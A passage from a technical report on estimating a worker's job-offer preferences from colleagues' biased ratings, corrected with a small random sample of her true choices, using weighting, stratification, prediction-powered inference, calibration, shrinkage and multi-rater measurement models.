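| Offers on the list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colleagues' mean rating | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share Ana would accept | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Average gap | −0.05 | −0.45 |
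| Offers in her file | 90 | 10 |

Over the whole list, the average gap is −0.25, so the right correction lowers the mean from 0.60 to 0.35. In the file, leaving chance aside, the average gap is only 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × (−0.45) = −0.09, because the file contains few postings, which the colleagues misjudge most. The employer would therefore conclude that Ana accepts 51% of offers instead of 35%.

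The repair is to weight each anchor by the inverse of its probability of selection. If π_i is the probability that option i becomes an anchor, and N is the number of options on the list, then

average gap = (1/N) Σ (choice_i − mean rating_i) / π_i

where the sum runs over the anchors. An offer in her home town had a probability of 90/1,000 = 0.09, so each of those anchors stands for about 11 offers. A posting had a probability of 0.01 and stands for 100. The weighted average is (1,000 × (−0.05) + 1,000 × (−0.45)) / 2,000 = −0.25, as it should be. The price is that ten anchors now determine half of the estimate, which makes it much noisier.

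This works only if, within each kind of offer, whether an offer is in the file is unrelated to Ana's answer. Managers may well have offered her postings only when they had heard she was keen. In that case, the ten postings in the file are unusual, and weighting by kind doesn't remove the error.

In an extreme case, the file lists only the offers Ana accepted, so every anchor counts as 1. If the colleagues' mean rating for those offers is 0.57, the average gap is +0.43 and the corrected mean is 1.03, which would impossibly have Ana accepting 103% of offers. No weights can fix this, because refusals had no chance of entering the file.

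Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this kind of selection on housing data. They studied methods that average a model's predictions over many cases and correct the result with a smaller set of true values. They had the true price for all 46,418 observations but treated only some as known, and made high-priced observations 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be among the known ones. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the known prices. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

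The employer could not reliably detect such a problem from the data. It can compare the offers in the file with the rest of the list by pay, place or length, and a large difference is a warning. But as Song and colleagues point out, such a comparison can use only what is known about every case, and the employer does not know Ana's answers to the other offers.

When the employer draws the anchors itself, it knows each π_i because it set those probabilities. The simplest design is to number the offers and draw a hundred at random, so that each offer has a 0.05 probability of being drawn and all the weights are equal. Ana has to answer every question that is drawn. If she skips the awkward ones and the employer replaces them with easier ones, the selection of anchors depends partly on her reluctance to answer.

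### Drawing from strata

A simple random draw of a hundred offers could by chance include 60 postings or only 40. *Stratified sampling* prevents this. The employer sorts the offers into groups, called strata, using anything it knows before Ana answers, and draws a set number at random from each. It then multiplies the average gap in each stratum by that stratum's share of the list and adds up the results. If the employer drew 50 anchors from each half of the list, chance differences in the mix would no longer affect the estimate.

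The employer can also take more than a proportional share of anchors from some strata. A natural choice is the offers on which the colleagues disagree, since nobody seems to know what Ana would do there. The standard rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, is to draw from each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the gaps within it.

Neyman's rule often improves only modestly on allocating anchors in proportion to group size. Suppose the colleagues disagree about 500 offers and agree about 1,500, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. With 100 anchors, Neyman's rule assigns 36 to the disputed offers and 64 to the others, while proportional allocation assigns 25 and 75. Using Neyman's rule lowers the standard error of the average gap only from 0.036 to 0.035. Taking 90 anchors from the disputed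 offers and 10 from the others would roughly double the standard error, to 0.072.

Concentrating anchors on the offers that colleagues disagree about is also risky, because c_i may be largest where all twelve agree, as they may about Oslo. An employer that drew anchors only from the disputed offers would not detect a large c_i on the others.

For the same reason, every stratum needs a non-zero probability of selection. If the employer had left out postings entirely, the average gap across its hundred anchors would have been −0.05 and the corrected mean 0.55. The formula cannot correct for this, because nothing in the sample represents the offers that were excluded. Song and colleagues call this requirement *positivity* or *overlap*. In practice, the probability should not be tiny either, because a single answer could then get an enormous weight.

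### Covering the offers that matter

The employer should draw its anchors from the same list of offers whose ratings it wants to correct. Anchors about Saturday shifts show how wrong the colleagues are about Saturday shifts. The colleagues might be equally wrong about promotions, but the employer can't check that with these anchors. If it adds a new kind of offer next year, such as a four-day week, it needs some anchors for that too.

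This conflicts with wanting the choices to have real consequences. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that measuring what people will really pay requires a finished product to sell them. The employer can let a lottery decide whether Ana works next Saturday, but it can hardly do the same with a year in Oslo or a promotion to a post that does not exist yet. If it used only choices with real consequences, the largest offers could never become anchors.

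A reasonable compromise is to ask about large offers only hypothetically, and about small ones both hypothetically and for real. Comparing Ana's two sets of answers about small offers gives an estimate of her hypothetical bias, which the employer can use to adjust her answers about large ones. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grew with the amount at stake, so an adjustment based on Saturday shifts may be too small for Oslo. The employer can check the adjustment against even a few real decisions about large offers, collected whenever the company has such a post to fill. These decisions would not be a random sample, so the employer should not simply add them to the others.

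### Keeping the observers from seeing the answers

Suppose Ana mentions at lunch which offers she has turned down, and her colleagues move their ratings of those offers halfway towards her answers. The average gap on the anchors shrinks from −0.25 to −0.125. This makes the correction worse, because the colleagues' ratings of the other 1,900 offers are as wrong as before but the employer now corrects them by only half as much. The employer arrives at a mean of about 0.475, when the truth is 0.35.

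Song and colleagues measured a similar effect, which they call *double-dipping*, on the housing data. They trained a model to predict prices and then used some of the same observations to correct its predictions. When the model trained on 1,000 observations from outside the study and 1,000 from inside it, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. The intervals were also about a third as wide as those based on the known prices alone, so the results looked precise. When the model trained only on outside data, the intervals contained the true value 88% to 97% of the time. Double-dipping did little harm when there were 23,000 outside observations, presumably because the 1,000 reused ones had little influence on the model.

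With human observers, the easiest safeguard is for the employer to collect and store the colleagues' ratings of all 2,000 offers before it draws the anchors and asks Ana about them. The colleagues then cannot take special care over the anchors, because nobody knows yet which offers those will be. The employer can also use the finished ratings to group the offers into strata by how much the colleagues disagree. Ana should not see the ratings before she answers, because her colleagues' expectations may sway her.

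The same colleagues should rate the anchors and the other offers, under the same instructions. If the employer asked three especially thoughtful colleagues to rate the anchors again, it would measure the bias of those three and apply it to the ratings of all twelve. Changing the wording can cause a similar error. Asking "Is this right for Ana?" about the anchors and "Would Ana accept?" about the other offers would produce two different biases.

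For a language model, the instructions include the whole prompt, and a new version of the model counts as a new observer. Ana's past answers must not be in the prompt when the model rates the same offers. But her answers can also help the model, as they helped GPT-4 in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Song and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting* when the same data have to both help the model and correct its ratings. The employer divides Ana's hundred answers into five groups of twenty, shows the model four of the groups, and has it rate the offers in the fifth. The employer repeats this until the model has rated every anchor without seeing Ana's answer to it. For the remaining 1,900 offers, the employer averages the model's ratings from all five rounds. The method suits models better than people, because colleagues who have heard Ana's answers cannot forget them between rounds.

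## Estimating the shared bias and subtracting it

The employer draws 40 of the 2,000 offers at random, and Ana accepts 18 of them, a share of 0.45. Her colleagues' mean rating for the same 40 offers was 0.62, so they overrated her willingness by 0.17 on average. Their mean rating for the whole list was 0.60. Subtracting 0.17 gives 0.43, so Ana would accept about 860 of the offers, compared with the uncorrected estimate of 1,200.

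### The constant correction

This is the simplest way to use anchors. Write y_i for Ana's choice on offer i (1 if she accepts, 0 if she refuses), r̄_i for her colleagues' mean rating of it, n for the number of anchors and N for the number of offers on the list. Then

estimated bias = (1/n) Σ (r̄_i − y_i)

corrected average = (1/N) Σ r̄_i − estimated bias

where the first sum runs over the anchors and the second over the whole list. If the employer drew more heavily from some strata than from others, it uses the weighted average gap instead, as in the survey-weighted version in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026).

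The correction assumes that the employer chose the anchors at random, that the colleagues rated them the same way they rated everything else, and that Ana answered sincerely. It does not require the ratings to be accurate.

With only 40 answers, the estimate is still quite uncertain. If the gaps between choice and rating have a standard deviation of 0.40, their average has a standard error of 0.40/√40 = 0.063, so the 95% interval is 0.43 ± 0.12, or 0.31 to 0.55. Using only Ana's answers, the employer would have estimated 0.45. A yes-or-no answer with that average has a standard deviation of 0.50, so the margin would have been 0.15. The 24,000 ratings therefore reduced the margin by about a fifth, as would asking Ana about 22 more questions.

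Better ratings would reduce the margin further, but only to a point, because Ana either accepts an offer or refuses it. Suppose her probability of accepting were 0.1 for some offers and 0.9 for the rest, and her colleagues knew the exact probability for each offer. The gaps would still have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the margin with 40 anchors would be 0.09.

Survey statisticians have used this method for decades. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to a 1976 article by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who called it the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its newer name and extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients. This report's term for the corrected average is the *prediction-powered estimate*.

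The survey literature also gives an exact variance for a finite list, which is the usual variance multiplied by 1 − n/N. With 40 anchors out of 2,000 offers, this correction narrows the interval by only 1%. It matters more when the list is short, and if the employer asked Ana about every offer, there would be no sampling error.

### Why bad ratings leave the average unbiased

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the ratings contribute:

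corrected average = (mean choice on the anchors) + (mean rating on the list − mean rating on the anchors)

For Ana, this is 0.45 + (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.43. A constant bias no longer affects the estimate. If every colleague had rated every offer 0.10 higher, both ratings in the brackets would rise by 0.10 and their difference would stay the same. The employer learns from the ratings only that the colleagues found the 40 offers it happened to draw slightly more attractive than the list as a whole, so it lowers Ana's 0.45 by 0.02.

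The estimate is unbiased because the anchors are drawn at random. Over many repeated draws, the mean of Ana's choices on the anchors would average out to the share of the whole list that she would accept, which is the number the employer wants. The mean rating on the anchors would average out to the mean rating on the list, so the second bracket would average out to zero, and the sum would average out to the right number. This holds even if the ratings are inaccurate or have nothing to do with Ana. If the colleagues had rated every offer 0.90, the bracket would be zero in every draw, and the estimate would just be the mean of Ana's choices on the anchors.

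But an unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single draw. If the colleagues had rated at random, the second bracket would be pure noise, and adding it to Ana's average would make the estimate worse.

### Choosing a weight for the ratings

The obvious remedy is to give the second bracket less weight when the ratings are poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, do this with a number λ:

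estimate = (mean choice on the anchors) + λ × (mean rating on the list − mean rating on the anchors)

With λ = 1 this is the prediction-powered estimate, and with λ = 0 it does not use the ratings. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the term in brackets still averages to zero. The weight mainly affects the margin of error. Changing λ from 0 to 1 moves Ana's estimate only from 0.45 to 0.43.

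When the list is much longer than the set of anchors, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1/n) × [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, r̄) + λ² Var(r̄)]

The middle term is the benefit of ratings that rise and fall with Ana's choices, and the last term is the noise they bring in. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(y, r̄) / Var(r̄)

The best weight is also the slope of a regression line that predicts Ana's choices from the ratings. (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic divide by a further 1 + n/N because they treat the anchors and the remaining options as separate samples. For Ana, this would change the weight by 2%.) At the best weight, the variance is Var(y)(1 − R²)/n, where R is the correlation between choices and ratings.

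The table shows the results for 40 anchors if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30. Ana's colleagues match the first row. Without any ratings, the margin is 0.15.

| Correlation between ratings and choices | Best weight | Margin at weight 1 | Margin at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

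In the second row, the ratings contain some information about Ana, but using them at full weight is worse than ignoring them. Song and colleagues show that, in general, full weight improves on the anchors alone only if Var(r̄) is less than twice Cov(y, r̄), which means the best weight must be above one half.

As the last row shows, colleagues who reliably get Ana's preferences backwards are as useful as colleagues who get them right, provided the weight is negative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) makes the same point about automatic scores for machine translation. The share of human judgments such scores can save is about the square of their correlation with the human judgments, so a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 saves about 36%. (Because the paper compares translation systems, the correlation is between differences in scores.) The two kinds of score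 don't need to be on the same scale, since the weight also converts units. If Ana's colleagues had rated offers out of 10, the best weight would have been a tenth as large.

In one simulation, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimated the average of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, using predictions equal to the true value plus noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, their weighted estimate performed like the unweighted one, which uses the predictions at full weight. When it was 2, the weighted estimate performed like one made without predictions. When it was 1, the weighted estimate did clearly better than both, because the gaps between predictions and true values then vary as much as the true values themselves. Using the predictions at full weight therefore gains nothing, but a weight of one half cuts the variance roughly in half.

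### When poor ratings add nothing

The employer does not know λ* and has to estimate it from the same 40 answers. When anchors are few, errors in the estimated weight can reduce precision by more than the ratings increase it. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their method always improves on intervals that use only the true outcomes, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee holds only as the number of anchors grows very large, while people want to use ratings when they have few anchors.

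For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate beats the anchors alone only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.35 with 10 anchors and 0.16 with 40. Ana's yes-or-no answers are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for her. Her colleagues' correlation of 0.6 is well above both. If the correlation were 0.2, it would be close to the threshold, and the employer could expect almost no improvement from adding the colleagues' ratings.

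Estimating the weight from the anchors biases the final estimate, although the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The usual formula for the interval also treats the estimated weight as known, so it always gives a narrower interval than the anchors alone, even when the ratings are random numbers. A narrower interval is therefore not evidence that the ratings helped. One experiment used predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure, that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

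Cross-fitting, this time with two halves of 20 anchors, fixes both problems. The employer estimates a weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. The estimate is unbiased again, but the required correlation for normal data rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.24 for 40 anchors. In the AlphaFold experiment, the cross-fitted estimate began to beat the labels alone at about 20 labels, while the version without splitting did so at about 10.

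Weighting is still reasonable despite this. Mani and colleagues show that if the ratings are completely unrelated to the outcome, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of about 5% with 40 anchors. Using the same ratings at full weight would increase it by 36%. The employer can also fix the weight beforehand if it has good reason to think it knows how good the ratings are, for instance from earlier work with the same raters. In an illustration with yes-or-no labels, Mani and colleagues found that with 20 labels no method was best throughout a plausible range of rating quality, but with 50 the weighted estimate was.

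A single weight can also leave useful ratings unused. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is a variable X plus noise, X is 1 on average, and the prediction is (X − 1)² − 1. As X increases, the prediction falls until X reaches 1, then rises. These opposite trends cancel, so the prediction's overall correlation with the outcome is zero and the best single weight is 0. But using the predictions only where X is above 1, with a weight of about 0.4, reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same rule applies to the anchors and the rest of the list.

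Ana's colleagues could produce this pattern if they ranked offers to work with other people in the same order as she would, but reversed her order for offers to work alone. The employer could then give each kind of offer its own weight. But it would first need to find the pattern in 40 answers, which adds estimation error.

### Where one constant does harm

So far the employer has wanted a single number, the share of offers Ana would accept. A constant correction can be harmful if the employer also wants to know which offers she would accept.

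Half of the offers on the list are social, such as leading a team or staffing a trade fair, and half are solitary, such as writing a manual from home. The 40 anchors happen to include 20 of each kind.

| | Social | Solitary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating on the anchors | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Share of anchors Ana accepted | 8/20 = 0.40 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 18/40 = 0.45 |
| Estimated bias | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
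| Mean rating on the list | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| After subtracting 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| After subtracting each group's own bias | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

If the estimated biases are right, the colleagues' ratings were only 0.02 too low for solitary offers and 0.36 too high for social ones. After the employer subtracts 0.17 from every rating, the solitary ratings are 0.19 too low and the social ratings are 0.19 too high. The overall average is right only because these two errors cancel. An employer planning solitary work would have done better with the raw ratings.

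Subtracting the same constant from both groups of offers does not improve comparisons between them. The colleagues' ratings show Ana preferring social offers by 0.30 both before and after the correction, but her own choices suggest that she prefers solitary offers by 0.08. Mozer proves that comparing two groups with one pooled correction leaves an error equal to the difference between the groups' biases, which here is 0.36 − (−0.02) = 0.38. More anchors would make the estimate of the constant more precise but would not reduce this error. The solution is to correct each group separately.

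Mozer also recommends comparing the gaps across groups as a routine check. With 20 anchors in each group, the difference of 0.38 between the two biases has a margin of about 0.22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the employer divided the offers in twenty different ways, it should expect about one division to show a difference larger than its margin even if the bias were the same everywhere. It is safer to choose the groups before looking at Ana's answers. The employer can use the mixture equation from the first section to choose them, because projection produces a large bias where the colleagues' wishes differ most from Ana's.

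### Shrinking uncertain corrections

Each separate correction uses fewer anchors, so it is noisier. Each group's estimated bias has a margin of about 0.15. If the employer split the offers into ten kinds, with four anchors for each, the margins would be around 0.35 and the corrections might introduce more error than the bias does.

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between one constant and a separate constant for every group. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall one:

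shrunken bias = B × (group's estimated bias) + (1 − B) × (overall estimated bias)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_g)

Here n_g is the number of anchors in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the gaps within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across groups. When a group has many anchors, B is close to 1 and the group's correction is mostly its own estimate, but with few anchors it is mostly the overall correction.

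In Ana's data, σ is about 0.35. If the employer takes τ to be 0.10, B is 0.62 for a group of 20 anchors. The correction for social offers falls from 0.36 to 0.29, and the one for solitary offers rises from −0.02 to 0.05. For a group with four anchors, B would be only 0.25.

With only two groups, the employer can't reliably estimate τ, which measures how much biases vary between groups, so it has to assume a value or take one from data on other people. If it assumes too small a value, the method treats real differences as noise and brings back the error of using a single constant. Shrinkage reduces noise by adding a little bias to each group's correction, so it improves accuracy on average over many groups, but not necessarily in each one.

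### Predicting choices from ratings and features

Groups are a crude way to describe offers that also differ in pay, length and distance from home. A regression can handle several such features at once:

expected choice_i = α + β r̄_i + γ_1 x_i1 + γ_2 x_i2 + ...

In *calibration*, the employer fits this equation to the anchors, where it knows both the ratings and Ana's choices, and uses it to predict her choice on every other offer. Each x is a feature of the offer, and each γ measures how far choices depart from the ratings as that feature changes. With β fixed at 1 and a single feature that is 1 for social offers and 0 for the rest, the regression gives α = 0.02 and γ = −0.38, which reproduces the two group corrections.

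The slope β allows for ratings that are wrong about differences between offers and not just about their level. If β is 0.5, a difference of 0.20 between two ratings corresponds to a difference of only 0.10 in Ana's probability of accepting. With no features in the equation, the slope for Ana's colleagues is about 1, the same number as the best weight in the table above. This is no coincidence. The fitted line passes through the anchors' averages, 0.62 for the ratings and 0.45 for the choices, so its average prediction over the whole list is

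0.45 + β × (0.60 − 0.62)

which is the weighted estimate with β in place of λ. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the two methods are also equivalent to a first approximation in the more general case where anchors and other options are separate samples.

One especially useful feature is cheap to collect, namely what the colleagues would choose for themselves (v̄_i in the mixture equation). Solving that equation for their average belief about Ana gives

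m̄_i = (r̄_i − w v̄_i) / (1 − w)

If the colleagues' beliefs about Ana are roughly right, the employer can estimate the two coefficients without knowing w by regressing her choices on the colleagues' ratings and their own wishes. With w = 0.4, the coefficients would be about 1.67 for the ratings and −0.67 for the wishes. The colleagues rated Oslo at 0.50 and would have gone themselves with probability 0.80, so the corrected figure is 1.67 × 0.50 − 0.67 × 0.80 = 0.30. This removes their projection but not their mistaken belief, since Ana's true probability is 0.20. If the colleagues project so heavily that their ratings nearly match their own wishes, the regression cannot separate the effects of the two, and the coefficients will vary widely from one set of anchors to the next.

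### Keeping probabilities between 0 and 1

Subtraction can produce impossible answers. If the colleagues give a social offer 0.20, subtracting 0.36 leaves −0.16. The usual solution is to make the correction on the *logit* scale. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and it can take any value from minus infinity to infinity. The regression becomes

logit(probability that Ana accepts offer i) = α + β logit(r̄_i) + γ_1 x_i1 + ...

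and converting the result back always gives a number between 0 and 1. Without the features, this is a form of *Platt scaling*, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for the outputs of classifiers.

A constant shift on this scale changes ratings by different amounts. Subtracting 1.5 from the logit divides the odds by about 4.5, which lowers a rating of 0.95 to 0.81, 0.75 to 0.40, and 0.20 to 0.05. This seems more realistic than subtracting the same amount from each rating, since an offer that already looks unlikely has little room to fall. Ratings of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so the employer has to move them slightly inwards first, for example to 0.01 and 0.99.

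Logistic regression can also go wrong with few anchors. If Ana refused every promotion among the 40, the estimated effect of "promotion" goes to minus infinity, and the model predicts that she would never accept one. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero prevents this.

*Isotonic* calibration doesn't assume a straight line, only that a higher rating never leads to a lower prediction. The employer sorts the anchors by rating. Wherever Ana accepted a larger share of one group of offers than of the group rated just above it, the employer merges the two and uses their combined acceptance rate, so the predictions form a staircase. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, with enough data, no other non-decreasing adjustment of the ratings gives an estimate of the average with smaller variance. With 40 yes-or-no answers, the staircase may have only a handful of steps, and one changed answer can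 move them.

Adjusting the ratings alone will not correct the error about social and solitary offers. If two offers are rated 0.75 and 0.45, applying any increasing function to the ratings leaves the first ahead of the second. To change the order, the employer needs other information that distinguishes the offers.

### What the random draw guarantees

A regression with the wrong features or the wrong shape can still be used to estimate the average soundly. Let g_i be its prediction for offer i. The employer averages g_i over the list and adds the average of y_i − g_i over the anchors. This is the prediction-powered estimate with g_i in place of the colleagues' rating, so the earlier proof still applies. A bad regression makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided the employer uses cross-fitting here too.

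In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared this approach with using the ratings directly. In one test, three language models classified 2,974 online comments as hate speech or not, to estimate how the frequency of hate speech differed between platforms. Wang and Li had human labels for 300 comments at a time. The human labels alone gave a typical error of 5.23 percentage points. Correcting the models' yes-or-no answers at full weight raised the error to between 5.67 and 6.25 points, while using the models' probabilities instead gave 4.84 to 5.78. When a regression first learned from the human labels how to use the models' output, the error fell to between 4.66 and 4.86. The regression approach had a lower error than human labels alone with every model on all three of their datasets.

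These results also support the employer's decision to ask Ana's colleagues for probabilities rather than just a yes or no. At full weight, errors were 3% to 21% smaller with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers from the same models. With a regression correction, the advantage was at most about 4%.

There is no such guarantee for a single offer. For an offer that is not an anchor, the corrected rating is r̄_i minus whatever bias the model predicts for it. Leaving aside the colleagues' individual biases and random errors, which mostly average out, the remaining error is

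c_i − (predicted bias for offer i)

A random draw lets the employer estimate the average of this quantity over the list and subtract it. The quantity may still be large for a particular offer if the model leaves out features that drive the colleagues' mistakes.

For Oslo, the true value is 0.20, and the constant correction gives 0.33. If the employer counts the posting as social, because Ana would join a new team, the group correction gives 0.14 and the shrunken correction gives 0.21. The regression on the colleagues' own wishes gave 0.30. The shrunken correction is closest here, but the employer cannot know that, because even if asked, Ana would only answer yes or no.

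Social offers may also differ in a way that nobody recorded. Suppose Ana accepts any social offer that includes her friend Ben and refuses nearly all the others. A correction of 0.36 would then be too large for the offers with Ben and too small for the rest, even though it would be exactly right on average. More anchors of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.36 more precise. To correct the individual offers, the employer would have to think to record who else is on the team.

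## Using other people's data when the target has made few choices

Suppose Ana has time to answer only four questions. The average gap has a standard error of 0.40/√4 = 0.20, which is larger than the bias of 0.17 that the employer wants to correct. If sixty other employees have answered questions about their own wishes, and colleagues have rated them too, the employer can find out how colleagues misjudge people in general and correct their ratings of Ana accordingly. Or it can set the ratings aside and learn from the sixty employees' choices which features of an offer people care about. The employer then needs Ana's few answers only to estimate how much she cares about each feature.

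### Self-reports from many targets

Personality researchers often have data of the first kind, because they ask people to describe themselves and then ask their friends or coworkers to describe them. In 2000 the psychologist Michael Eid published a model for such data, the *correlated trait-correlated method minus one* model, or CTC(M−1). A "method" here is a type of rater, and M is the number of types. The model has a separate factor for every type except one, the reference. If the reference is the self-report, the factors measure how the other raters' descriptions differ from it.

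Take a single question, such as how likely a person would be to accept the year in Oslo, and let k number the targets. Write s_k for the target's self-report and r_jk for the rating by observer j:

s_k = T_k + error

r_jk = a + g T_k + C_k + B_jk + error

T_k is the target's self-report without its random error. The numbers a and g define the straight line that best predicts ratings from self-reports. C_k is the remaining error that all observers of target k share, and B_jk is the error specific to observer j. Both average zero across targets and are uncorrelated with T_k.

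If each target has only one observer, C_k and B_jk cannot be separated. *A CTC(M−1) Model for Different Types of Raters* extends the model to several interchangeable observers per target, such as coworkers of the same rank, and can then separate the bias that raters share from the bias of each individual rater.

The separation relies on comparing covariances across targets. Suppose everyone answers two versions of the question, and the answers have these covariances:

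| Answers compared | Covariance | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The target's two answers | 1.00 | Var(T) |
| One answer by the target, one by an observer | 0.50 | g Var(T) |
| One answer each by two observers of the same target | 0.40 | g² Var(T) + Var(C) |
| One observer's two answers | 0.60 | g² Var(T) + Var(C) + Var(B) |

The first two rows give g = 0.5, so g² Var(T) is 0.25. The variance of the shared bias is therefore 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and that of the individual bias is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Of the 0.60 consistent variance in an observer's ratings, 42% reflects the target's self-report, 25% is shared bias and 33% is individual bias. Without the self-reports, all 0.40 of the variance that two observers share would look like knowledge of the target.

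### Reputation and consensus

The *trait-reputation-identity* model, which McAbee and Connelly introduced in 2016, divides similar data differently. Leaving out the coefficients that scale each factor, it is

self-report = trait + identity + error

rating by observer j = trait + reputation + uniqueness of observer j + error

The trait is what the target and the observers agree on. Identity is the part of the self-report that no observer confirms, and reputation is what the observers agree on with each other but not with the target. All the factors are uncorrelated.

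In *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*, Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022) used this model with 571 employees in five samples, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness. Each employee described themselves and was described by two coworkers. The researchers divided ratings of job performance in the same way as ratings of personality. For all five traits, the part of personality that employees and coworkers agreed on predicted the agreed part of the matching kind of performance.

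Reputation contains some useful information about a person. Wihler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Connelly and others that estimated 20 relationships between personality and outcomes such as task performance. The trait factor was related to the outcome in 4 of them, and reputation was in 13. Coworkers may notice things about people that those people miss. But when the goal is to predict what Ana would accept, reputation counts as shared bias wherever it disagrees with her choices.

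Hoffman and others analysed job-performance ratings in 2010. According to a summary by Wihler and colleagues, they found that 62% of the variance was peculiar to the individual rater, 19% was common to raters of the same kind, such as peers or supervisors, and only 3% to 8% came from actual performance. Averaging twelve peers' ratings of the same person would reduce the 62 to about 5 but leave the 19 unchanged. Some of that 19 may be real information, since peers see work that supervisors don't. These figures are for performance, and preferences could be easier or harder to judge.

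The *trifactor* model has no reference rater at all. For item i of a questionnaire, it is

rating = intercept + common factor of target k + perspective of observer j on target k + factor specific to item i + error

again leaving out the coefficients. The common factor is whatever the observers agree on, and the model's purpose is to produce a score for it without the quirks of single observers. The item factor allows for the fact that two people who answer the same question about "crying" will agree partly about crying and not only about unhappiness in general.

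In ratings of 1,080 children aged 2 to 18 by their mothers and fathers, the share of variance common to both parents differed greatly between items. It was about 41% for "sad or depressed" but less than 1% for "has to be perfect", while the share specific to one parent was similar for both items (26% and 25%). Parents with a history of depression also rated their children as unhappier than the common factor implied. The model can detect this when only one parent has been depressed. If both have, their exaggeration becomes part of the common factor and raises the child's score for unhappiness. Adding the parents' diagnoses to the model as predictors can remove this error, much as recording the colleagues' own wishes helped with Ana.

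Little was known about when the trifactor model works well, so Soland and Kuhfeld (2021) tested it on simulated ratings in *Examining the performance of the trifactor model for multiple raters*. They varied the sample size and the model's specification and compared fit, bias and how often the estimation converged. Such simulations can test whether the model recovers the common factor, but not whether that factor is what the target wants.

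The three models put the same parts of the data under different names:

| Part of the data | CTC(M−1), self-report as reference | Trait-reputation-identity | Trifactor, observers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and observers agree | Trait | Trait | Common factor |
| Only the target reports it | Trait | Identity | Missing |
| All the observers report it, but not the target | Shared rater bias | Reputation | Common factor |
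| Only one observer reports it | Individual rater bias | Observer uniqueness | Perspective |

CTC(M−1) is the natural choice for inferring preferences. If Ana secretly wants to retrain as a pilot, CTC(M−1) includes this wish in its measure of her preferences, while the trait factor in the second model excludes it because no colleague knows about it. The trifactor model would be worse if the employer added Ana's self-report as a thirteenth rating, because the common factor would still reflect the twelve colleagues' ratings and her disagreement with them would count as a personal quirk.

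### What carries over to a new target

Subtracting T_k from the observers' average rating in CTC(M−1), and ignoring individual biases and random errors, gives the total shared bias for target k:

a + (g − 1) T_k + C_k

The employer can learn a, g and the usual size of terms like C_k from other employees' data, but not Ana's own C_k.

The simplest thing to borrow is the average bias. Suppose each of the sixty employees answered 40 questions, and colleagues overrated their willingness by 0.08 on average. The sixty estimated biases have a standard deviation of 0.12. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.063, so part of that spread is sampling error. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of about √(0.12² − 0.063²) = 0.10 for the true biases. This is the τ in the shrinkage formula, which we could not estimate from Ana's data.

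Before Ana answers anything, the best guess is therefore that her colleagues overrate her by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose her first four answers give an estimate of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20. The formula gives her own data a weight of 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.20, so the combined estimate is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With her 40 answers, which give an estimate of 0.17, the weight would be 0.71 and the combined estimate 0.14.

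Subtracting the average bias does not correct for projection, however. If the sixty targets have similar wishes, on average, to the people who rate them, projection errors average about zero. The colleagues may badly overestimate how much travelling appeals to everyone who dislikes it and underestimate how much it appeals to everyone who loves it, but these errors cancel out across the sixty targets, leaving no average bias to subtract.

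The slope g does reveal projection. If the colleagues' beliefs about a target are right, their mean rating is (1 − w) times the target's wish plus w times their own mean wish, so g = 1 − w and a = w v̄_i. For Oslo, with w = 0.4 and v̄_i = 0.80, g is 0.6 and a is 0.32. Sixty people's answers can give a much more precise estimate of g than Ana's four. Solving the line for Ana's mean rating of 0.50 gives (0.50 − 0.32)/0.6 = 0.30, which matches the result of the regression on the colleagues' own wishes in the previous section.

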